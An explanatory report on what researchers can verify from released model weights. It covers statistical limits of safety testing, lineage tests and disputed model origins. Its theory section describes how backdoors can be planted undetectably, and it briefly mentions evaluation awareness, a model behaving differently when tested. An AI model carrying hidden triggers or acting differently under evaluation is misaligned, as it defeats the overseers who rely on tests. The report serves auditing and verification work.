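# What outside researchers can and cannot verify from released model weights

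## What a weight release contains and what it leaves out

A large language model takes in text and computes, for every word or word fragment in its vocabulary, the probability that it comes next. Models differ mostly in their weights, the billions or trillions of numbers that training adjusts. The architecture is the fixed sequence of calculations that uses these numbers. Together, the weights and architecture determine the probabilities the model computes for a given input. Some developers keep the weights on their own servers and sell access, as Anthropic does with Claude and OpenAI with most of its GPT models. Users of these closed models send text and get text back. Other developers publish the weights, so anyone with enough hardware can run the model, alter it and record its internal calculations.

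An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, even if the developer releases nothing else. A fully open model also comes with its training data and code, and usually with intermediate checkpoints, which are sets of weights saved at particular points in training. Lambert's *Open Language Models* (2026) treats openness as a spectrum and puts NVIDIA's Nemotron models in the middle because NVIDIA publishes much but not all of the data behind them. People often call both kinds of model "open", but the best-known "open" releases mostly include only the weights. None of the sixteen notable releases in Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) includes the data recipe required by the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open source.

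Going by Lambert's list and the rivals that Amazon (2026) chose for its model Ergo, the leading open-weight families of late 2026 are DeepSeek, Moonshot AI's Kimi, Zhipu's GLM and Alibaba's Qwen from China; Mistral Large from France; and Ergo, Meta's Muse Spark Open, Thinking Machines' Inkling and NVIDIA's Nemotron from the United States. The fully open families include OLMo, Pythia, SmolLM, Marin and Apertus. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put the strongest open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, 93 days behind the first publicly available proprietary model to reach its score, and Ergo 177 days behind. Outsiders who study released weights are therefore studying models a few months behind the best publicly available ones, though companies may have better models that they haven't released.

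### Inside the download

*How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) requires an open-weight model to come with at least the complete weights, the tokenizer, a full description of the architecture, and enough code to compute the model's whole probability distribution for any input. The tokenizer splits text into words and word fragments, called tokens, and gives each one a number. Most releases also include a chat template, a licence and a model card, in which the developer describes the model and reports its test results.

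OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes a fairly typical release. The larger of the two models has 36 layers and 116.8 billion weights, of which about 5.1 billion are used for any one token. Each layer holds 128 alternative blocks, or "experts", and a small routing calculation picks four of them per token. OpenAI stores the experts' weights at 4.25 bits each, using a form of rounding called quantization, so the file takes up 60.8 GiB and the model fits on one data-centre processor. The tokenizer has 201,088 entries. Anyone can check these statements by opening the files and counting.

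The chat template affects every later measurement. It turns a conversation into a single stream of tokens, with special markers showing where each message begins and who wrote it. OpenAI's version distinguishes system, developer, user, assistant and tool messages, and separates the model's reasoning from the answer that users see. OpenAI warns that the models perform best only when people use this format correctly. For instance, the person running the model should delete the reasoning from earlier turns in a long conversation. An outsider who gets the format wrong may test a weaker or less cautious model than the one OpenAI trained.

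Larger releases have the same parts. The repository page for Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, a model with 2.8 trillion weights, offers the weight files, a model card, the company's own licence and custom loading code. Amazon's page for Ergo includes a few lines of sample code that load the tokenizer and apply the chat template. Few people own machines that can run a model of Kimi's size. As a partial remedy, Michaelov and colleagues point to public services such as the National Deep Inference Fabric in the United States, which gives researchers free access to the internal states of widely used open-weight models. Licences can also limit access. Lambert contrasts permissive licences, such as MIT and Apache 2.0, with custom terms that restrict certain uses or require a separate agreement above a revenue threshold.

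### What developers usually keep back

Developers build an assistant in two stages. In pretraining, they adjust the weights to predict the next token across a very large body of text. This produces a base model, which continues text fluently but does not yet behave like an assistant. In post-training, they shape its behaviour with example conversations and rewards. Training with rewards is called reinforcement learning. The model makes many attempts at a task, a scoring procedure grades them, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. Developers seldom release this scoring procedure with the weights, although it is the closest thing to a working definition of what they wanted.

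The gpt-oss card gives much less detail on training than on architecture. OpenAI describes the pretraining data as trillions of tokens of text with a focus on science, coding and general knowledge, filtered for harmful content. It describes the post-training as similar to that of its closed model o3, on problems from "coding, math, science, and more". Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes that model as a further post-trained version of the earlier Kimi K3, with reinforcement learning across "hundreds of downstream domains". These descriptions give the method and rough scale, but not enough detail for a reader to rebuild either model or tell which behaviours earned a reward.

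Weight releases usually also leave out training code and intermediate checkpoints. Without checkpoints, outsiders cannot find out when in training a behaviour appeared or which batch of data came just before it.

A weight release also leaves out the system around the model. Michaelov and colleagues list what may stand between a user and the weights in a commercial product: a system prompt (instructions the provider places before the user's message), filters on inputs and outputs, web search, customization from past conversations, and a decoding strategy (the rule for picking each token from the computed probabilities). The release also omits the provider's logs of what people asked and received. Moonshot AI was already serving Kimi K3.1 Pro through its apps and programming interface when it promised the weights by 4 November 2026. Someone who downloads the files gets a model of that name,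 but not the prompts or filters that shaped what the apps' users got.

### What anyone can do with the weights

With the weights in hand, anyone can compute the exact probability that the model gives to any text, up to small rounding differences between machines. For a text of tokens x₁ to xₙ the calculation is a sum over positions:

log P(x₁…xₙ) = Σₜ log P(xₜ | x₁…xₜ₋₁)

A chat window provides only samples from the model's output distribution. If a particular dangerous reply has a probability of one in a million, a tester who relies on sampling needs about a million tries on average to see it once, while a tester with the weights can find its probability in one calculation. Michaelov and colleagues give the example of a camper who forgot her pillow and stuffs an old sweater with something else. The model's single most probable continuation may be neither "leaves" nor "water", so it would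 not show which of the two the model assigns a higher probability. Asking the model for its probabilities does not settle this either, because the numbers it writes may not match the ones it computes.

The weights also let researchers see the activations, the intermediate values that the model computes while processing an input. Researchers study these with probes, simple classifiers that predict some property (such as whether a statement is true) from the activations alone, or with sparse autoencoders, networks that split activations into many rarely active features for people to interpret. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the model uses it. To test use, researchers change the activations while the model runs and observe the output, which is called steering. The most common form replaces an activation h with h + αv, where v is a direction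 that researchers associate with some concept and α sets the strength. These methods require white-box access, meaning access to weights and activations, rather than black-box access, which is limited to inputs and outputs.

Fine-tuning means training the model further on data of one's choosing. It serves as a safety stress test, since anyone who downloads a model can try to train its caution away. Before releasing gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI fine-tuned it for biological and chemical misuse and for cyberattacks, and concluded that even then the model stayed below the company's threshold for "High" capability. OpenAI kept those versions private, but outsiders can repeat the attempt on the public weights. They would probably have less computing power and less practised methods, so a failed attempt would be weaker evidence than a successful one.

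Finally, anyone can compare checkpoints. When one model is trained from another's weights, subtracting the earlier weights from the later ones gives a weight difference. Kimi K3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro are such a pair, and both are public. Their weight difference contains the net effect of all the post-training between them, but no record of the tasks or rewards that produced it.

Michaelov and colleagues conclude that weights are enough for evaluating a model, comparing it with others and studying its behaviour through its outputs. One reason is that a downloaded model stays the same, while a closed model can change between versions. They cite a test of whether numbers are prime, on which the scores of two closed models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, shifted by as much as 60% between the March and June 2023 versions. Another reason is that a researcher can run a downloaded model apart from any surrounding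 product, and so knows that the behaviour comes from the model.

Weights alone are only sometimes enough for research into internal mechanisms. Questions about the influence of training data may require the data itself, checkpoints, or gradients (the calculations of how each piece of data would shift the weights). Several training runs from different random starting points allow stronger conclusions still. Even interpreting a benchmark score can depend on knowing what was in the training data. If the test questions were included, the score may overstate the model's ability, and an outsider who doesn't know the overlap cannot correct for it. Amazon reports that it kept the data for its in-house test tasks out of Ergo's training, but readers have no direct way to check this.

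### Claims about the artifact, its history and its use

A statement about an open-weight model can concern the artifact (what the weights do and compute), its history (how the developer produced them) or its use (what people receive from a service). The gpt-oss model card contains a safety claim of each kind. OpenAI writes that the models follow its safety policies by default (artifact) and that it filtered the pretraining data for harmful content, especially hazardous biosecurity knowledge (history). It also writes that the models served through its own products have system-level protections, which other companies running gpt-oss may need to replicate (use).

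A check on a claim can confirm it, refute it or bound it. For example, counting the layers of gpt-oss-120b confirms that it has 36. If a developer claimed that its model never gives instructions for making a weapon, one reproducible counterexample would refute the claim, and anyone could use the public weights to reproduce it.

Much of the useful evidence about behaviour bounds a claim, meaning that it limits how false the claim can be under stated conditions. OpenAI says its models are "designed to" follow its policies by default, which describes an intention. Outsiders can test whether the published weights, with the correct chat template and no special instructions, rarely comply with forbidden requests. Suppose a tester draws 3,000 such requests at random from a large collection and the model complies with none. If the true compliance rate were 0.1%, this would happen only about one time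 in twenty, because 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05. The tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.1% for requests like those, in that format and at those settings.

The count depends on the test conditions. A backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, would not affect the count if no test request contained the trigger. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, may also make the model behave differently in the test than it does elsewhere.

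The filtering claim is harder to verify. An outsider can measure how well gpt-oss answers questions about dangerous biology, but the results can't settle the claim, because a real filter can let material through and the model might have learned little about the subject for other reasons. Direct confirmation would require the data before and after filtering, plus evidence that OpenAI trained this model on the filtered version. The claim about use is even harder to check from the weights, because two companies can run identical copies of gpt-oss, one behind strict filters and the other with none. A tester would have to examine each service.

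### Are training choices inspectable?

Thinking Machines Lab, an American AI company, had just released two Inkling models when it published *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026). One of its arguments for open weights is that all models carry the assumptions and biases of the people who trained them, and "open weights make those choices inspectable and revisable". Two months later, in *OPEN-1B* (2026), Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, who trained a small model whose every training step outsiders can re-run, were much more critical of ordinary weight releases. They argue that the data and methods behind open-weight models remain opaque to varying degrees, so users cannot know what biases or preferences the developer put in. Researchers have already measured the political leanings of several such models, but Donaghy and colleagues argue that other preferences are hard or even impossible to detect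 until somebody happens to analyse the domain in which they appear.

Anyone with a model's weights can change its behaviour by fine-tuning, without knowing where that behaviour came from, though it is less certain that this fully removes what was there before. Whether the weights can be inspected is harder to say, because it depends on what one hopes to learn. They contain the effects of the developer's choices about data and rewards but no record of the choices themselves, and different choices can have similar effects. For example, one developer might delete dangerous biology from the training text, while another might leave it in and reward refusals. A user who asks both models a forbidden question may get much the same unhelpful reply.

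White-box access can sometimes tell such cases apart. If a little fine-tuning on harmless data brings back detailed and correct answers, the knowledge was probably already there, and the second history is more likely. The tester still would not know what the rewards were or what else they reinforced. This tester also knew to ask about biology, whereas the objection from Donaghy and colleagues is strongest for preferences nobody has thought to look for.

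So the dispute depends on how much anyone can infer about the training process from the finished weights, and on how well a search works when the searcher does not know the target. The evidence would favour Thinking Machines if methods correctly recovered data or rewards from weights alone when tested on models with a known history. It would favour the other side if skilled auditors with full access missed preferences that someone had deliberately trained in, or if no available test could distinguish models with quite different training histories.

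## What theory says inspection and testing can prove

Outsiders with more skill and computing power can learn more from released weights, but some limits are mathematical. Tests that find no failures can lower the upper bound on a model's failure rate, but not to zero. Some hidden behaviours are infeasible to detect even with access to every weight, and different training runs can produce the same model. These results depend on assumptions that real models and tests may not meet.

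### What clean tests show

The bound for 3,000 clean requests in the previous section comes from a general formula. Suppose a model fails on a fraction p of the prompts its users send, and a tester draws n of those prompts independently. The chance that the tester sees no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which this chance drops to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

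Statisticians call the approximation the rule of three. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026), which applies related methods to AI agents, traces such bounds back to at least 1934.

A tester who runs 10,000 prompts without a failure can therefore put the failure rate below about 0.0003. To estimate failures in deployment, *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) multiplies the failure rate by the number of queries. For a model used 100 million times a day, 10,000 clean tests can't rule out 30,000 failures a day, though the true number may be much lower, or zero. Lowering the bound to one failure a day would take about 300 million clean tests, as many prompts as users send in three days.

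The formula also requires independent draws. Running 90 prompts 100 times each gives 9,000 replies, but it tests far fewer inputs than running 9,000 different prompts. Developers' own reports can be hard to use for this reason. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) cites an OpenAI result based on repeated attempts at a single task, and an Anthropic result that counts tasks with 30 attempts at each. Neither count can be used directly in the formula. A failure rate reported as 0% without the number of trials can't be used directly either, and it may have been rounded.

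Most importantly, the bound covers only the distribution the prompts came from. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) uses the example of AdvBench, a public set of 520 harmful requests. A clean run of that size gives an upper bound of 0.57%, but only for requests like those. Real users may phrase things differently, and a model may have learned to refuse the wording of well-known tests. Open-weight models also have no single population of users. A hospital, a software company and a group of hobbyists may all run the same file, and outsiders rarely see their logs.

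Testers also want to know how likely the next test run is to reveal a new kind of failure. Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, compare this to estimating the probability that the next animal a naturalist sees belongs to a new species. The classic Good–Turing estimator divides the number of species seen exactly once by the number of animals seen. If 20 kinds of failure each occurred exactly once in 10,000 test runs, the estimated chance of a new kind on the next run would be about 0.2%. Li and colleagues construct an upper bound on this chance that, unlike an ordinary confidence bound, stays valid even if the developer keeps checking it and stops testing once it looks low enough. Their basic method assumes independent draws from the deployment distribution. An extension lets the tester draw from a different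 distribution, but only if the tester knows how the two differ.

Computing exact probabilities from the weights helps only a little, because a model can word a harmful answer in a huge number of ways and users can send a huge number of prompts. With gpt-oss's vocabulary of 201,088 tokens, there are about 10⁵³ possible ten-token prompts. Any sample leaves out nearly all of them, so no number of clean results can confirm that a model never does something, although a single failure shows that it does.

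Tests that produce no harmful replies can be strong evidence for claims about rates. Kaur compares the hypothesis that a model gives harmful replies at a certain rate with the hypothesis that it does so at half that rate. If the higher rate is 1%, then 520 prompts without a harmful reply shift the odds towards the lower rate by a factor of about 14. If the higher rate is 0.1%, the factor is only 1.3.

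Better attacks can help more than extra prompts. Kaur imagines an attack that succeeds 90% of the time against an unsafe model and 10% of the time against a safe one. One failure of that attack is as much evidence of safety as about 4,400 clean prompts in the 0.1% case. White-box access should make stronger attacks possible, including fine-tuning. But if fine-tuning draws harmful replies from nearly every model, its success does little to distinguish cautious models from others.

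The bound on the failure rate protects least against a backdoor, because a saboteur who knows the trigger doesn't need to draw prompts at random. The saboteur may be able to trigger at will a behaviour that ordinary users would set off once in a trillion prompts.

### What inspecting every weight shows

An inspector who has the weights can look for signs of a backdoor without waiting for its trigger to turn up. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that for some models, finding such signs is infeasible. In their example, a bank hires a company to train a model for approving loans. The company keeps a secret key that lets it get any application approved by altering a few details. The bank checks the model's accuracy on ordinary applications and finds nothing wrong.

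One can state their definition of "undetectable" as a game. The trainer secretly flips a coin and trains either a clean model or a backdoored one. The inspector receives the model, examines it by any efficient method, and guesses which it is. The inspector's advantage is

| P(guesses "backdoored" when it is backdoored) − P(guesses "backdoored" when it is clean) |

An inspector who guesses blindly has an advantage of 0, and one who is always right has an advantage of 1. The backdoor is undetectable if every efficient inspector has a negligible advantage. An inspector is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of a size parameter n. An advantage is negligible if, for every constant c, it eventually shrinks faster than 1/nᶜ. The game has a black-box and a white-box version, depending on the inspector's access.

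Goldwasser and colleagues proved that a backdoor can be hidden from black-box testing in any model, and from white-box inspection in two kinds of network with one hidden layer (a single layer of units between input and output). Publishing the training data along with the weights would not expose the white-box backdoor. Someone who read the weights of a model with the black-box backdoor might notice that the backdoor was there, but still couldn't efficiently find a single input that triggered it.

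These results depend on cryptographic assumptions. The white-box proof for one kind of network assumes that no efficient method can find short vectors in high-dimensional lattices, which are regular grids of points. The proof for the other kind assumes that no efficient method can find a planted clique, which is a hidden group of nodes in a random network that all connect to one another.

In November 2026, Anthropic reported a quantum algorithm for some problems on *structured* lattices. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of cryptographers, assessed the work in *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). The panel reported that Anthropic found no better quantum attacks on unstructured lattice systems, and no better classical attacks on mainstream systems of either type. The 2022 proof assumes that problems on general lattices are hard, so the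 new algorithm does not seem to undermine it.

Goldwasser and colleagues call their white-box construction a proof of concept, partly because developers normally give a network random starting weights and then train the whole network at length. They leave open whether these backdoors would survive further training. They proved that anyone can convert a network into one that gives the same outputs but that gradient descent, the standard training method, cannot change. However, a user who tried to fine-tune such a network would presumably notice that the training had no effect.

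*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) extends the white-box result to a class of deep networks. The first layer must stay fixed at random values and compress its input, the later layers must roughly preserve distances, and the inputs must be whole numbers from a limited range. Even with unlimited computing power, an inspector can do little better than guess whether such a network has a backdoor. If the first layer compresses n numbers to m, the inspector's advantage over guessing is at most about √(m/n), ignoring logarithmic factors.

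This backdoor lets its owner take any input and find a different one that gives almost the same output. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, nobody else can efficiently find such a pair. Clean models contain these pairs too, so an inspector who found one would still have no proof of tampering. Bogdanov and colleagues also report that, in the earlier lattice-based construction, people without the key can efficiently find stronger manipulations than the key provides. The key to that backdoor therefore gives its owner no special power, even though the backdoor is hard to detect.

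The newer guarantee is strong only when the first layer compresses its input greatly. Bogdanov and colleagues ran a small demonstration on pictures of clothing, in which the first layer reduces 784 pixel values to 256. This makes √(m/n) about 0.57, which is far from negligible, and they leave the precise figure for such cases to future work. The theorem also doesn't cover ordinary language models, because developers train all their layers. Bogdanov and colleagues mention a 2024 extension to some language models, but it requires even the clean model to contain deliberately scrambled programs and remains far from practical.

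Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024), in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, found a limit that does not depend on cryptography. In their version of the game, an attacker may have replaced part of the training data, and the detector receives the trained weights and some clean examples. If examples can take infinitely many values, no single detector works for every kind of clean data and every backdoor, even when the clean and tampered examples must differ by a set amount. Every detector does no better than a coin flip on some combination of clean data and backdoor.

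If the number of possible examples, |X|, is finite, reliably detecting tampering requires a training set of very roughly √|X| examples. For greyscale pictures of 28 by 28 pixels, that is more than 10⁹⁰⁰ pictures. Even exact knowledge of the clean data is not enough, because the detector still has no information about what the tampered examples look like. A detector built on correct assumptions about the attacker can do much better.

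### From the weights back to the training run

An inspector may also want to know how the developer trained a model that has no backdoor at all. One obstacle is that different weights can compute the same thing. Take a tiny network with two hidden units, where g is some fixed function:

f(x) = 3·g(2x) + 7·g(5x)

Swapping the units gives 7·g(5x) + 3·g(2x). The weight file lists its numbers in a different order, but the output is the same for every input. Two training runs with different random seeds could easily produce different orders. Large models have many more possible rearrangements. Someone could reorder the 128 experts in one layer of gpt-oss-120b in about 4 × 10²¹⁵ ways without changing what the model computes, provided they reordered the routing weights to match.

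Different data can also produce exactly the same weights. In gradient descent, each step moves the weights according to the average gradient over a batch of examples:

new w = w − η × (average gradient)

Here η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. Suppose a model has a single weight w, and the loss on an example x is ½(w − x)². The gradient is then w − x. Starting from w = 0 with η = 0.1, a batch containing 1 and 5 moves the weight to 0.3. So does a batch containing 2 and 4, because both batches average 3. Doubling the loss and halving the learning rate also gives 0.3. Nobody could tell from the final weight which data or objective the trainer used. Reward functions add further ambiguities.

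In *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) studied unlearning, in which a developer tries to remove the influence of particular data from a trained model. Using standard models and datasets, they found substitute batches that left out the data in question but produced the same updates to within a small error. They concluded that a developer can't prove from the weights that it never trained on something, and that an audit can only check whether it followed a particular procedure. *Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning* (2026) proves more generally that almost any dataset can be changed by an arbitrarily small amount so that another dataset that shares no examples with the changed one can produce the same course of training from start to finish.

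Such matches are rare, though. *The Measure of Deception* (Dixit, Hui and Saab, 2025) bounds the volume of possible data whose gradients match those of a given example to within a tolerance ε. Under mild conditions, this volume shrinks at least as fast as ε^((d−r)/2) as ε decreases, where d is the number of dimensions of the data and r is a smaller number that depends on the model. A forger would therefore need very unusual data, which an auditor could pick out with statistical tests. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (2024) reports that existing forgeries are easy to detect anyway, because their gradients don't match closely enough.

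Both reassuring results assume that the developer has handed over the batches it says it used, so they don't apply for someone who has only the final weights.

Weights can still show that some training histories are much more likely than others. A model that writes fluent Finnish almost certainly trained on a lot of Finnish text, though its fluency doesn't identify which documents it trained on.

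### Worst cases and ordinary models

The undetectability theorems prove that a determined trainer could hide something in certain models. They don't show that ordinary developers do this, and the theorems cover networks that differ a lot from the language models people download. Many of the faults that outsiders look for, such as skewed training data or a badly chosen reward, come from developers who weren't trying to evade inspection.

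The theorems don't show that scanners fail on released models either. A scanner can assume that the trigger it is searching for is short. A worst-case attacker would use a long one, but a real attacker might not. Pichler and colleagues say that detection can work in specific scenarios, and point to methods that have succeeded. Measuring how well scanners work in practice requires experiments on clean models as well as backdoored ones. Pichler and colleagues observe that almost all published defences report results only on backdoored models. A scanner that flagged every model would get a perfect score on such a test.

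## Tracing a model's ancestry from its weights

Researchers can often tell from a model's final weights which earlier model its developer started from, though they can seldom tell which documents or rewards the developer used. Training from scratch begins with random numbers, which partly determine the pattern of weights in each hidden unit. Fine-tuning the finished model usually changes these patterns only a little. If the units of two models line up one by one, the models almost certainly share an ancestor, because two separate random starts would not produce the same arrangement.

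A model's lineage is the set of earlier models whose weights it derives from. Like the filtering claim for gpt-oss, claims about lineage concern a model's history, but outsiders can check them much better.

### Testing for separate random starts

*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) presents a statistical test that needs only the weights of two models. Its null hypothesis, the assumption that the tester tries to reject, is that the models began from separate random initializations. Models that did so count as independent however they were trained, even if they learned from the same data or one learned from the other's outputs.

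Suppose models A and B have the same architecture. The tester first scores how similar they are, for instance by measuring the distance between their corresponding weights. The tester then makes T copies of A, shuffles the hidden units of each copy at random, and scores each copy against B. As the previous section explained, shuffling the units doesn't change what a network computes. The p-value is

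p = (1 + number of copies at least as similar to B as A is) / (T + 1)

With 999 copies, none of them as close to B as A itself, p = 1/1000 = 0.001.

The shuffled copies make a fair comparison because random initialization is equally likely to put the units in any order, and standard training methods treat all units alike. Shuffling the units before training therefore gives the same result as shuffling them afterwards. If A and B are independent, A is no more likely than any of its copies to be the closest match to B, so it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of ranking first among 1,000 candidates. Statisticians call such copies exchangeable. But if B derives from A, unit 17 of B still resembles unit 17 of A, and shuffling destroys that resemblance.

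These assumptions need to hold for only one of the two models, so a developer can test a rival's model against its own without trusting the rival's account of its training. The p-value still limits the risk of a false accusation.

Very small p-values would require a huge number of copies, so Zhu and colleagues also devised a shortcut. In each layer, they pair every unit of A with a unit of B so that the overall match is as close as possible. They then check whether the pairing follows the original order, with unit 1 matched to unit 1, unit 2 to unit 2, and so on. For independent models the pairing is a random shuffle, whose statistics are known exactly, so the tester can compute a p-value directly for each layer and then combine them.

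Zhu and colleagues ran the tests on all 210 pairs of 21 public models with the architecture of Meta's Llama-7B. The tests identified all 69 related pairs. With the shortcut, the p-values for related pairs were too small for 64-bit arithmetic to represent. One of the related models, Llemma, descends from Llama 2 through CodeLlama, with about 750 billion tokens of further training along the way, more than a third of Llama 2's original training. The shortcut also linked Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French company Mistral, to Llama 2-70B.

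Comparing outputs worked much worse. CodeLlama descends from Llama 2, but its next-token probabilities were further from Llama 2's than those of two unrelated models, the original Llama and Amber.

### Models that someone has altered or disguised

The first test requires two models of the same shape, and someone who fine-tunes a model can easily defeat it by shuffling the hidden units so that they no longer line up with the original's. A large p-value is therefore weak evidence that the models were trained separately if the developer had a reason to hide the model's origin.

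The second test by Zhu and colleagues relies on the structure of the feed-forward blocks in most current language models. Each hidden unit in these blocks multiplies two numbers, called the "gate" and "up" values. Both are weighted sums of the block's input, and the gate value passes through a fixed function before the multiplication. Shuffling the units without changing the output therefore requires moving each unit's gate and up weights together.

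The tester runs both models on the same text and pairs their units twice, first by gate values and then by up values alone. The two pairings agree if the models are related, no matter how someone has shuffled the units, and should agree no more than chance would predict if the models are unrelated. The test works even when the models have different numbers of layers and units.

This second test has no mathematical guarantee on its false-alarm rate, so Zhu and colleagues checked it on the 141 unrelated pairs among their 21 models. The scores were spread almost evenly between 0 and 1, as genuine p-values would be. The researchers also trained two OLMo models on the same data from different random starts and found no sign that the shared data caused false alarms.

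Zhu and colleagues imitated a determined copier by replacing the 32 feed-forward blocks of Vicuna, a descendant of Llama 2, one at a time. They made each replacement twice as wide, started it from random weights, and trained it to reproduce the old block's outputs. The test still linked every replacement to Llama 2. This suggests that simple disguises are unlikely to work, though Zhu and colleagues could not try every disguise.

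The test can also locate the shared parts. Meta had reported making Llama 3.2-1B and Llama 3.2-3B by pruning Llama 3.1-8B, that is, removing parts of the larger model and training what was left. Zhu and colleagues compared every block of the small models with every block of the large one and identified which blocks Meta had probably kept. Within each block of the 3B model, Meta had cut the number of hidden units from 14,336 to 8,192. In the first block, the only one for which they plotted the matches, the remaining units came from throughout the original block rather than from one end.

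*AWM* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar method on 60 related and 90 unrelated pairs of models. The method produced no false alarms and no misses. The related pairs covered six kinds of later training or modification, including long further pretraining, reinforcement learning, pruning, and "upcycling", which turns an ordinary model into one with many experts. Each comparison takes less than 30 seconds on a single consumer graphics card. By the formula for clean tests in the previous section, zero errors would put the false-alarm rate below 3.3% and the miss rate below 4.9%, each with 95% confidence. These bounds assume that the pairs were independent draws from the cases outsiders meet in practice, which is probably too generous.

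These methods are much better at refuting a claim of training from scratch than at confirming one. A match with an older model refutes the claim, but if there is no match, the developer may still have started from a model nobody else has, or disguised the model's origin in a way nobody has tested. A match also doesn't show how two models are related. Zhu and colleagues point out that their tests can't distinguish a parent and child from two children of the same parent.

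### Rio de Janeiro's model

That last limit mattered in a dispute over Rio-3.5-Open-397B, which the city of Rio de Janeiro released in June 2026. According to the original model card, IplanRIO, the city's computing company, developed the model by post-training Alibaba's Qwen3.5-397B. AkitaOnRails' *The Rio 3.5 LLM Controversy* (2026) quotes this card and describes in detail what followed.

On 14 June, Nex-AGI, a laboratory at the Shanghai Innovation Institute, accused IplanRIO of merging two existing models. The accusation, set out in a GitHub post by the user 00INDEX (2026), was that each Rio weight was a weighted average of the corresponding weights in Qwen3.5 and Nex-AGI's Nex-N2-Pro. IplanRIO had credited Qwen but not Nex.

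An independence test could not have settled this. Nex-N2-Pro is itself a post-trained version of Qwen3.5, so all three models would have come out as related whether or not IplanRIO had used Nex. Nex-AGI instead looked at how the other two models differed from Qwen. If R, N and Q are the weights of Rio, Nex and Qwen, a merge has the form R = αN + (1 − α)Q. Subtracting Q from both sides gives

R − Q = α(N − Q)

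so Rio should differ from Qwen in the same direction as Nex does, but by a smaller amount. The best estimate of the mixing coefficient is

α = (R − Q)·(N − Q) / (N − Q)·(N − Q)

where the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding up the results. Take a model with only two weights, where Q = (1, 2), N = (2, 4) and R = (1.6, 3.2). Then R − Q = (0.6, 1.2) and N − Q = (1, 2), and α = (0.6 × 1 + 1.2 × 2) / (1² + 2²) = 3/5 = 0.6.

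The formula produces a coefficient for any three models, so researchers also need to check how well it fits. One measure is the cosine between the two differences, which is 1 when they point in the same direction, as they do here. With millions of weights, unrelated differences would have a cosine close to 0.

Nex-AGI found α ≈ 0.571 and a cosine of 0.993 for the experts, which hold most of the weights. For the attention layers, which pass information between tokens, α was about 0.585 and the cosine was 0.986. If IplanRIO had fine-tuned Qwen on its own, the cosine would probably have been far lower. If IplanRIO had lightly fine-tuned Nex, α would have been near 1. In its complaint, included in *Rio de Janeiro's "homegrown" LLM appears to be a merge* (2026), Nex-AGI also reported that other fine-tuned models did not fit the formula.

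A uniform merge would give the same α everywhere and a cosine of exactly 1. The small deviations from this could come from rounding or a slightly different merging recipe, and they don't rule out a little extra training.

Nex-AGI's other evidence came from asking the model who it was. The city's service included a hidden instruction telling the model that it was Rio. Nex-AGI removed the instruction and asked 120 questions about the model's identity. The model answered "Nex" 95 times and never answered "Rio", and it recited details of Nex-AGI's history. These answers are weaker evidence than the weights, since a model can pick up another model's name from its training data. But they help with a question that the arithmetic leaves open. The three models would also lie on a straight line if Nex-AGI had made its model by extrapolating from Rio and Qwen, but that would not explain why the Rio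 model called itself Nex.

AkitaOnRails found the weight analysis strong but did not repeat it, and noted that Nex-AGI had an interest in the result. IplanRIO itself confirmed the merge and apologized in its corrected model card, prefeitura-rio's *Rio-3.5-Open-397B*. It said it had meant to release a version trained further under the guidance of a stronger model, but had uploaded the merged starting point by mistake. It promised to upload the right file as soon as possible. *Prefeitura do Rio é acusada de cópia ao lançar modelo de IA* (Gonçalves, 2026) quotes a statement in which IplanRIO added that it had chosen merging because it was efficient and cheap for the city, and that both models' licences allowed it.

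The weights therefore refuted the first account of how IplanRIO had made the published file. The weights can't show whether the upload was a mistake, or whether a further-trained version existed at the time. If IplanRIO publishes such a version, outsiders can subtract the merged weights from its weights to see how much the further training changed them.

### Huawei's Pangu model

In July 2025 a group calling itself HonestAGI made a similar accusation with much weaker evidence. *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (Yoon, Chun and colleagues, 2025) argued that Huawei had built Pangu Pro MoE by upcycling Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 14B, although Huawei said it had trained the model from scratch.

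Each attention layer has four main weight matrices. Yoon and colleagues calculated the standard deviation of the numbers in each one, which measures how widely they are spread. This gave four curves per model, showing how the spread changes from the first layer to the last. The curves for Pangu and Qwen-2.5 14B had an average correlation of 0.927, while most pairs among the twelve models they compared fell between 0.3 and 0.7. As a check, they showed that the curves stayed similar in known cases of fine-tuning and upcycling.

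The Decoder's *Huawei pushes back on AI model plagiarism claims* reports that Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied the claims. The lab said it had developed the model in-house and trained it from scratch on Huawei's Ascend chips, without further training anyone else's model. It acknowledged using some open-source code, which it said it had properly licensed and marked. HonestAGI's analysis later disappeared from GitHub.

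The correlation is weak evidence because it reduces each matrix of millions of numbers to a single one, leaving a few dozen points per curve. Two smooth curves that both rise with depth will correlate strongly whatever their origin, and developers who use similar architectures and training settings might well get similar curves. Some pairs within the Qwen family reached 0.9. Twelve models, several of them related, are also too few to show how often unrelated models would reach 0.927.

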